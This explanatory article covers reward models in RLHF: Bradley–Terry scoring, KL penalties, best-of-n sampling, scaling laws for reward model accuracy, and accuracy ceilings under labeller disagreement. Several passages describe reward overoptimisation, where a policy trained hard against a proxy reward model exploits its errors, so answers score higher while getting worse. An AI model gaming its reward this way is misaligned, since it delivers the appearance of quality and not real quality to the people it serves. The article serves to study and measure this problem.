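# Scaling laws for reward models, and when preference training stops improving against human judgement

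## What is a reward model, and how is a language model trained against one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. To train it, developers have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model until it tends to give the picked answer the higher score. They then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and some papers call the reward model a preference model.

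The method began outside language, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and marked the one they liked better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the idea to pretrained language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to produce summaries that people preferred to ones written by humans. The method is now a routine stage in building an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) presents it alongside two other stages, training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

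A reward model imperfectly imitates the judgements of the people who labelled its data, so a language model trained hard enough against it can end up giving answers that score higher but are worse. Scaling laws for reward models aim to predict, before anyone pays for a training run, how large the reward model must be and how many comparisons it needs to support a given amount of training before the answers get worse. These predictions have to allow for human judges who disagree and make mistakes.

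### From one choice to a score

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare summaries of posts from the website Reddit. One of the posts comes from a woman planning her wedding. She is anxious about shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. The labellers saw two machine-written summaries. In one, she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. In the other, she simply expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The first is slightly wrong, since she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and the second is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. (The researchers picked this pair to show how hard the task can be.)

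Each of those seven votes is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer was preferred. The dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released contains 64,832 comparisons. Choosing between two answers is easier than giving each a mark out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. However, a label only shows how one answer compares with the other, so the preferred answer may still be wrong, as Lambert points out.

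To build the reward model, researchers usually take a language model that can already read the prompt and the answer and add a small output layer that produces one number instead of the next word. Call that number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often:

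P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function, written σ, applied to the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* notes. The difference in two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

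Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with the smallest edits they could. Changing a few words in a summary about someone's body image raised its score by 1.0, which means the reward model predicted a 73% chance that a person would prefer the edited version. Another small edit improved a summary about a smashed phone and a tarantula but lowered its score by 0.64, so the reward model wrongly gave the improved version only a 35% chance of being preferred.

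Training needs a measure of how wrong the current scores are. For a comparison with a labelled winner w and loser l, the pairwise logistic loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller made. If the winner is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. The pressure to widen the gap equals the probability the reward model had assigned to the loser, so pairs it already gets right with confidence hardly change it, while confident mistakes change it a lot. When labellers split, the loss settles the gap somewhere in between. For the seven votes on the wedding summaries it is lowest at a gap of log(4/3), or 0.29, which translates back into the 57% of votes that the first summary received.

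The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. Researchers who want to plot scores therefore have to choose a zero point, often the average score of the language model before it was trained against the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality, and that a reward model should be judged by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, its calibration, and what happens when someone uses it.

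Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the labelled winner higher. Guessing gives 50%. Only the sign of the gap between the two scores counts, and if seven labellers split four to three on a pair, no model can match more than four of their labels. Calibration measures whether the size of the gap correctly predicts how often the higher-scored answer wins. If a model is well calibrated, the higher-scored answer wins about 73% of the time among pairs with a gap of 1. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked this at Anthropic against crowdworkers' choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the sigmoid curve closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning the higher-scored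 answer won somewhat more often than the gap implied. The check covers answers like those in the training data, but optimisation tends to produce answers unlike them.

### Optimising the language model for the score

In this setting, the language model is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the policy before optimisation against the reward model, and there are two common ways of moving away from it.

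Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. For the wedding post, the reference policy writes, say, 16 summaries, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 when they collected data this way. The drawback is that the policy must generate n responses for every answer the user sees.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats over many prompts. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model this way, but once trained, a policy needs to generate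 only one answer per prompt.

Both methods push the policy away from the reference policy, and the standard measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the new probability of answer y, π_ref(y) the old one, and the sum runs over all answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and optimisation moves probability from A to C:

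| Answer | Reference policy | New policy | Log of the ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.916 | +0.458 |

The contributions add up to 0.275 nats. If the policy always answered C, the divergence would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, the largest that shifting toward C can produce. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero.

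For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so many papers plot results against the square root of the divergence, the distance d, which is 0.52 in the example. Bai and colleagues plotted reward this way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) followed them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI study that is the source of much of the field's vocabulary, and called the square root d.

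In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a charge for moving away. The policy then trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where β sets the price. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is exactly the KL divergence, and hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean something.

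The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If A, B and C start at 50%, 30% and 20% and score 0, 1 and 2, their new probabilities at β = 1 are 18%, 29% and 53%. Halving β raises C to 80%. Using the same reward model and starting point, Stiennon and colleagues ended up 3.8 nats from the reference policy at β = 0.10 and 19 nats away at β = 0.05. The choice of β varies widely in practice. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their runs.

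For best-of-n there is no need to estimate the divergence from samples, because a formula gives it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible answers are ranked by score, each has a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and u is uniformly distributed under the reference policy. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the best draw's position is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density gives the formula.

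| n | KL (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about four nats of KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* identifies this slow, logarithmic growth as the main limitation of best-of-n sampling and the usual reason to use reinforcement learning for larger divergences.

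The formula is exact only when there are no ties, meaning that no two draws are the same answer or share a score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that otherwise it is an upper bound. In their example, which has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the three-answer example, with C best and A worst, best-of-16 moves the policy 1.47 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The error can be large for one-word answers, but it is usually tiny for long texts, because a model hardly ever writes the same paragraph twice. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer, so if no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002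 nats.

### Score, verdict and considered wish

An answer can be "better" in three senses in these experiments. It can have a higher proxy reward, which is the score from the reward model that the language model is optimised against. It can win the judge's verdict, which is the choice that the labellers, or whatever stands in for them, would make between the same answers. Or it can be the answer people would prefer on reflection, with time to check the facts and think about their purpose.

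The proxy can disagree with the judge even about obviously bad answers. Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on summaries that were just the post's title, written once or twice. It scored the doubled title higher in about 42% of cases. Optimisation favours answers that exploit errors like this, which is why the judge's rating of the answers first rises and later falls as the proxy reward increases.

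Labellers' choices can also differ from what people would want on reflection. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred their summaries to human-written reference summaries, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that predicted those labellers' choices perfectly would have reproduced the same mistake.

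Measuring the gap between a proxy reward model and human judges takes many labels. Telling a win rate of 52% from one of 50% at two standard errors requires about 2,500 independent comparisons, which give only one point on one curve. Gao and colleagues wanted curves for reward models of many sizes, and the effects were small, so they replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth in the experiment.

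The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the gold reward, which is the gold model's score for the policy's answers. Because scoring an answer no longer required a person, they could test best-of-n up to n = 60,000. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea, testing their method on a simulated human, a classifier of product reviews that always picked the more positive text.

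Using a gold model in place of human judges simplifies the problem. The gold model always picks the answer it scores higher, so its labels never conflict as those of human labellers can. It is also built like the proxy models it judges, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human judges. The experiment also leaves out the gap between a judge's verdict and what a person would want after careful thought, because it treats the gold model's verdict as the true preference.

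## How does accuracy grow with model size and with the number of comparisons?

Three early studies, from 2020 to 2022, measured how a reward model's accuracy changes with its size and with the number of comparisons it trains on. In all three, people supplied the labels, and accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the model or the dataset doubled. The size of that gain differed between studies, as did whether doubling the model or the data helped more. In later experiments with millions of comparisons, both depended heavily on what the comparisons contained and which test measured accuracy.

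### Early measurements with human labels

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full range, this works out to about 3 points from three doublings of data and 11 points from a little over six doublings of model size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller.

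Larger reward models were also more accurate on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, a gain of about 1.7 points per doubling of model size, nearly the same as on the Reddit posts.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports a different balance between the effects of data and model size. WebGPT was an OpenAI system that searched the web and answered questions with references, and people compared pairs of its answers. The reward models had 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, with about 16,000 training comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, while each doubling of model size added only about 0.4, with more noise. At that rate, the 230-fold increase from the smallest model to the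 largest adds about 3 points.

Bai and colleagues trained seven models at Anthropic, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They made a single pass over the data, so the accuracy partway through a run roughly shows what a smaller dataset would have given. For comparisons about helpfulness they fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

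P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues did not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is conventional in machine learning, doubling the model's size adds 0.5 percentage points to accuracy and doubling the data adds 1.0. A hundredfold increase in data adds 6.9 points, which would take a 52-billion-parameter model from about 71.5% to about 78.5%. If the base is 10, the same increase adds only 3 points, and doubling the data adds less than half a point. The natural logarithm is more plausible, partly because it puts the effect of doubling the data close to the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues found. In any base, doubling the comparisons raises accuracy as much as making the model 4.4 times larger.

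| Study | Who judged | Model sizes | Training comparisons | Points per doubling of data | Points per doubling of size | A hundredfold more data, if the trend held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired labellers | 160M–13B | 8,000–64,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 7 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | Hired labellers | 760M–175B | up to 16,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 12 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 13M–52B | up to about 90,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7 points |

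Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in model size and amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that, in scaling laws generally, capacity limits a small model with plenty of data, while a large model with little data is limited by the number of examples. WebGPT used large models and a small dataset, so adding comparisons helped more than adding parameters. Stiennon and colleagues used smaller models and up to four times as many comparisons.

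When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the summary data, their simple formula failed because performance changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, instead of rising steadily with size. They wondered whether this was related to the data having come from a 6-billion-parameter model. Stiennon and colleagues' models span the same sizes, so their 1.8 points per doubling may average a large gain in the middle with smaller ones on either side. Extending that trend beyond 13 billion parameters could then overestimate the gains.

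Labels differ in consistency too. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Conflicting labels lower the highest accuracy any model can reach and leave less room for improvement with each doubling.

The same model's accuracy varies with the pairs in the test. Bai and colleagues found that it drops when both answers in a pair have high scores. Such answers tend to be close in quality and are rare in the training data. Optimisation produces high-scoring answers, so accuracy measured on ordinary answers is likely to overstate the reward model's accuracy on optimised ones.

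### The first few thousand comparisons

The straight lines don't extend down to very small datasets. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on labels from a gold reward model instead of from people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the trained models did barely better than guessing, which has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Above that number, models of every size improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

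Models of all sizes needed about the same number of examples before they started to learn, although larger models might be expected to need fewer. Gao and colleagues were wary of this result because it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and they said it might be a quirk of their setup.

They also tested whether the small datasets failed only because training ended too soon, since a model that sees each comparison once gets few parameter updates when there are few comparisons. They ran four passes over the same data, which gave as many updates as one pass over four times the data. The extra passes made no difference to the gold reward after optimisation, while four times as many fresh comparisons improved it substantially. At least in this setup, a developer with too few labels can't make up for the shortage by training longer on them.

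The figure of two thousand probably doesn't hold for every model. Bai and colleagues first trained their models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which gives a model a head start before it is trained on human labels. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on only about 7,000 expert-labelled comparisons, with and without earlier training on forum votes. The earlier training raised its accuracy at spotting well-written but wrong answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, the earlier training added only 2.3 points.

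### Straight lines in accuracy and power laws in loss

The early studies plotted accuracy against the logarithm of size or data and drew a straight line. Most scaling laws for language models describe the loss instead, in this form:

L = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

As C (the model size, the amount of data or the computation) grows, the loss falls toward a lower limit, L∞, at a rate set by α. Each doubling of C multiplies the part of the loss above L∞ by 2^(−α), so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

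In Bai and colleagues' formula, accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling adds the same amount and the predicted accuracy eventually passes 100%. With natural logarithms, the formula gives a 100-billion-parameter model 80% accuracy at about 17 million comparisons and 100% at about ten trillion. In practice, the gains must shrink much earlier, because no model can predict labels on which people themselves disagree.

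Disagreement between labellers also limits how low the loss can go. If labellers split three to one on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.56. A model that starts by guessing has a loss of 0.69, so it can improve by only 0.13 however large it grows. Gold-model labels never conflict, so the loss can in principle fall to zero. Experiments with gold models can therefore show longer runs of improvement than a developer using human labels would get.

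The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart over a modest range. Suppose accuracy starts at 72%, the ceiling is 80%, and the first doubling of data adds 1 point. On one curve every later doubling also adds 1 point, while on the other each doubling closes an eighth of the remaining gap to the ceiling.

| Increase in data | Constant gain per doubling | Constant share of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
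| 2 times | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 10 times | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| 100 times | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| 1,000 times | 82.0% | 77.9% |

The curves' predictions differ by less than half a point at ten times the data, and that difference is within the noise of most tests. Stiennon and colleagues varied their data only eightfold, so they could not have determined from their measurements which curve was right.

A family of models from 2025 does show the bend. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models of several sizes on a collection of 26 million comparisons and tested them on seven benchmarks. One of these consists of real people's preferences. The others cover such things as safety, factual correctness and resistance to showy style. For the four models built on the Qwen3 family the results were:

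| Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Gain per doubling of size | Human-preference benchmark | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70.9 | | 65.3 | |
| 1.7B | 75.2 | 2.9 | 67.6 | 1.5 |
| 4B | 77.8 | 2.1 | 69.5 | 1.5 |
| 8B | 79.3 | 1.5 | 70.6 | 1.1 |

The gain in the average score halves over fewer than four doublings of model size. A straight line through the scores of the two smallest models predicts about 81.6 for the largest, which is more than 2 points too high. The average isn't strictly an accuracy, because the benchmarks are scored differently and some involve choosing the best of several answers.

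The cleanest power law for a reward model comes from Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They first trained a model to tell whether two answers to a prompt came from the same language model, a task that needs no human labels and can use as much generated text as computing power allows. They then fine-tuned it on human rankings. Across five models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on the first task followed 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) almost perfectly, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the model size therefore cuts the loss by only 2.9%, and halving the loss would take a model about 12 million times larger.

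This loss measures how well a reward model tells language models apart, and the law may not carry over to human preferences. After fine-tuning, Dou and colleagues tested versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on questions where people had ranked the answers, and the two did about equally well. The fitted law predicts that the larger model's loss would be about 6% lower. Either that difference is too small to change many choices between answers, or the preference tests can't detect what the larger model has gained. Dou and colleagues favour the second explanation, that the tests are too narrow, because the larger model did better as a training signal.

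### What 15 million forum votes improved

Paid labelling rarely goes far beyond a few hundred thousand comparisons, so Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, used votes on public forums instead. From each StackExchange question they took two answers with different net votes and counted the one with the higher net vote as preferred. This gave about 15 million comparisons, on which they trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the loss on 12 test sets, none of which came from StackExchange.

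The results differed by type of test. On adversarial tests, where the rejected answer reads well but contains a planted error or misses the question, loss fell as a power law with more data at all three model sizes. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to optimise against a reward model, because many ways of fooling one rely on polished but wrong answers.

The largest model made most of the gains on objective tests, where a program or answer key decides which answer is correct. These tests covered coding, mathematics, specialist knowledge and following precise instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction-following, but its loss rose on another coding test and on difficult science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. A developer who had run only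 the two smaller models would have concluded that training on forum votes does little to help a reward model judge correctness.

More data did not help at any model size on subjective tests, which use someone's opinion as the answer. Wang and colleagues tested the models against the judgements of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, trained annotators following guidelines, and the language model GPT-4. In every case the loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

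A reward model's loss can rise while its accuracy stays steady, because it can make the same mistakes with growing confidence. If the model's score for the rejected answer goes from 1 point above the preferred answer's to 3 points above, the loss on that comparison rises from 1.31 to 3.05, but it still counts as one error.

Wang and colleagues investigated style as a possible cause. People and language models often prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text, even when the content is no better. The researchers measured those four features in each pair and fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from a weighted sum of the reward model's score gap and the differences in style. If a judge favours long answers and the reward model does not score them higher, the style terms account for the disagreement, which gives a fairer measure of how well the reward model assesses content.

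Correcting for style hardly changed the results for the trained annotators. It changed them considerably for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the change increased with reward model size and the amount of training data. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. So the missing benefit from size was partly due to the reward models and the evaluators favoring different styles.

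The loss still did not fall with more comparisons, even though the fitted formula also rescales the reward model's scores, which should remove most of the effect of growing overconfidence. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question, but they suspect that forum voters and the subjective judges differ on more than style.

Their analysis of the training run shows that the additional comparisons helped mainly on pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer. On held-out forum pairs of this kind, the reward model's accuracy began at 57% and improved slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the data. On pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, it reached 82% very early and stayed near that level. The model quickly learned that longer answers usually win, then used most of the 15 million comparisons to learn the exceptions. Early in training, its choices followed length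 more closely than the voters' choices did. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same bias in human-labelled data. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

Extrapolating from early training can be misleading. In the largest run, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, as the gradient norm briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues think the model had found a better way to represent preferences. A curve fitted to the first 12 million comparisons would not have predicted the drop, though it is hard to tell from one run whether it would happen again.

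### Which comparisons, and not only how many

Changing the source of the comparisons while keeping their number fixed can affect accuracy more than doubling the number several times. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums before choosing StackExchange.

| Training data | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | Tasks with a checkable answer | RMB, labelled mainly by GPT-4 |
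|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% |

Training on StackExchange data beat training on Reddit data by nearly 8 points at predicting human votes and by 17 on RMB, a broad benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the early studies, accuracy rose by one to two points with each doubling of data. At that rate, closing the smaller gap would take at least four doublings. Training on only the mathematics questions worked almost as well as training on the whole site, which suggests that careful voting matters more than coverage of the topics in the test.

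In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset generally rose with more data. The gain was largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where doubling the data added 2.4% to 4.7% on average, and the largest models gained least.

On RewardBench, a separate benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' dataset. Each dataset helped with particular tasks, and enlarging it did little for the others. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much training on all of it improves results over training on a tenth or a quarter of it.

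The early studies found steady improvement, but they mostly tested on comparisons collected in the same way as the training data. More data of one kind helps a model predict that kind of label. Whether it also helps on a different task depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Training on forum votes helped models spot planted errors but did not help them predict the preferences of Chatbot Arena users.

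Random errors in the labels do less harm than one might expect. Shen and colleagues deliberately reversed 30% of the labels in each dataset, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. At the lower end, a model that began at 70% accuracy would be right only 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The damage was small at the upper end because random reversals at this rate don't change which answer most labels favour. If 90% of people prefer answer A, reversing 30% of the labels leaves 66% in favour of A, so a model that learns the new proportions still chooses A, but with less confidence. Shen and colleagues observed this loss of confidence, as predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%. For close pairs, reversing 30% of labels shrinks the better answer's lead to 40% of its size, and detecting the smaller lead takes about six times as many comparisons.

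Liu and colleagues' Skywork project is the largest attempt to improve quality and quantity together. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million after two stages of checking. In the first stage, people verified labels under a strict protocol, using search engines to check factual claims and running computer code to test it. The researchers then tested a reward model trained on the data so far against these labels, and looked for new comparisons resembling the ones it got wrong. Several language models labelled these, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, which was automated, the researchers used the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-verified labels to select which of the remaining comparisons to keep.

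The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 over the seven benchmarks, above the 73.8 of the best earlier open model, which had about 40 times as many parameters (70 billion). The older model still scored higher on RewardBench, 95.1 to 90.3. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 often brought no improvement on newer tests, so a lead there is weak evidence that a reward model is better in general. They conclude from experiments with different versions of the data that its scale and curation both contributed. Parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy when the training data also differs.

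*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares adding new prompts to a reward model's training set with adding more answers to the existing prompts. Both helped, but new prompts helped more, as measured by the quality of the answers that the reward models picked from a batch, mainly on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Two datasets with the same number of comparisons can therefore differ in value if one has fewer distinct prompts.

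### Reward models that write out a verdict

Generative reward models are language models that read two answers and write which is better. Some give only the verdict, and others write out their reasoning first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained both kinds, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to choose the better of two short stories. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes.

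The models that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. They were also trained differently, by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict, so reasoning alone can't account for the advantage. The training method clearly mattered for a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned first. It agreed with the gold model 60.0% of the time when untrained, 64.7% with training to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% with reinforcement learning. In the early studies, no doubling of model size or data improved accuracy by nearly as much.

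In a separate run, Raychev and colleagues tracked the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model as reinforcement learning went on:

| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the gold model | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Each step used 16 prompts, so the whole run used about 4,800. Going from 50 to 100 steps added 3 points, from 100 to 200 added 7, and from 150 to 300 added almost 14. Each doubling over this range added more than the one before, so a forecast made halfway through would have been far too low. The Skywork results showed the opposite pattern.

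The 82% measures agreement with the gold model, which itself matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the smaller one would match the votes only about 69% of the time. Their mistakes probably overlap, since both models belong to the same family and the smaller one learned from the larger, so the true figure could be above or below 69%. The most accurate checkpoint was also not the best one for training a policy.

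*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted its scaling law to the reward that a policy gained from optimisation, rather than to accuracy. It varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

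## How accurate can a reward model be when labellers disagree?

A reward model isn't told who labelled a comparison, so where people disagree, it can't predict every label, however large it is or however much data it is trained on. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any model can reach on such labels. It is usually higher than the rate at which labellers agree with each other, although many researchers equate the two.

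### From agreement rate to ceiling

For a pair of answers, let q be the share of labellers who favour the more popular answer, so q is at least one half. A model that always chooses the more popular answer matches a random labeller with probability q, and no other rule does better. The highest expected accuracy on a test set is therefore the average of q over its pairs.

Most datasets have too few labels per pair to show q. Researchers usually report the agreement rate a instead, meaning how often two labellers pick the same answer. Two random labellers both choose the popular answer with probability q² and both choose the other one with probability (1 − q)², so

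a = the average of q² + (1 − q)²

The ceiling can't be lower than a. For any single pair, q exceeds q² + (1 − q)² by (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is never negative when q is between one half and one. The upper limit follows from the upward curve of q² + (1 − q)². Because of that curve, a given agreement rate allows the highest ceiling when every pair splits in the same proportion. Solving q² + (1 − q)² = a for q then gives

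a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% allows any ceiling from 73% to about 84%, depending on the mix of pairs:

| Mix of pairs | Agreement rate | Accuracy ceiling | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 73% | 73% | 0.37 |
| 25% unanimous, the rest split 76 to 24 | 73% | 82% | 0.41 |
| All split 84 to 16 | 73% | 84% | 0.44 |

On an evenly split pair, the best model matches a labeller's choice half the time, and two labellers also agree half the time. On a unanimous pair, both figures are 100%. If a test set contains only these two kinds of pair, the highest accuracy a model can reach equals the rate at which labellers agree. When every pair splits 84 to 16, the best model matches a labeller more often than another labeller would, because it always picks the majority choice, while either labeller may pick the minority one.

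The last column gives the minimum loss that disagreement allows, which is the average entropy of the labels, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). The mix with the highest accuracy ceiling also has the highest minimum loss, so a lower minimum loss doesn't imply a higher accuracy ceiling.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulation to test the common belief that a model can't agree with labellers more than they agree with each other. Two simulated labellers sorted items into two classes with some randomness, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Over 100 runs, the labellers' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with the labellers was about 0.35. The model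 fell short of the labellers' agreement when their choices depended heavily on information missing from its inputs. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above the labellers' agreement rate. By the same reasoning, a model can agree with a person more than that person agrees with themselves when labelling everything twice.

A reward model can benefit from learning from many people because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model learned only from crowdworkers' labels, but on about 320 comparisons it agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

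### What the derivation assumes

The formula applies only if the labellers come from one population and choose independently. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported is between researchers and crowdworkers, so it can't be used to calculate the ceiling on how well a model can predict crowdworkers' choices. That ceiling would be 100% if crowdworkers always agreed with each other and differed from the researchers on 37% of pairs, but 63% if the researchers were unanimous and 63% of crowdworkers sided with them on every pair.

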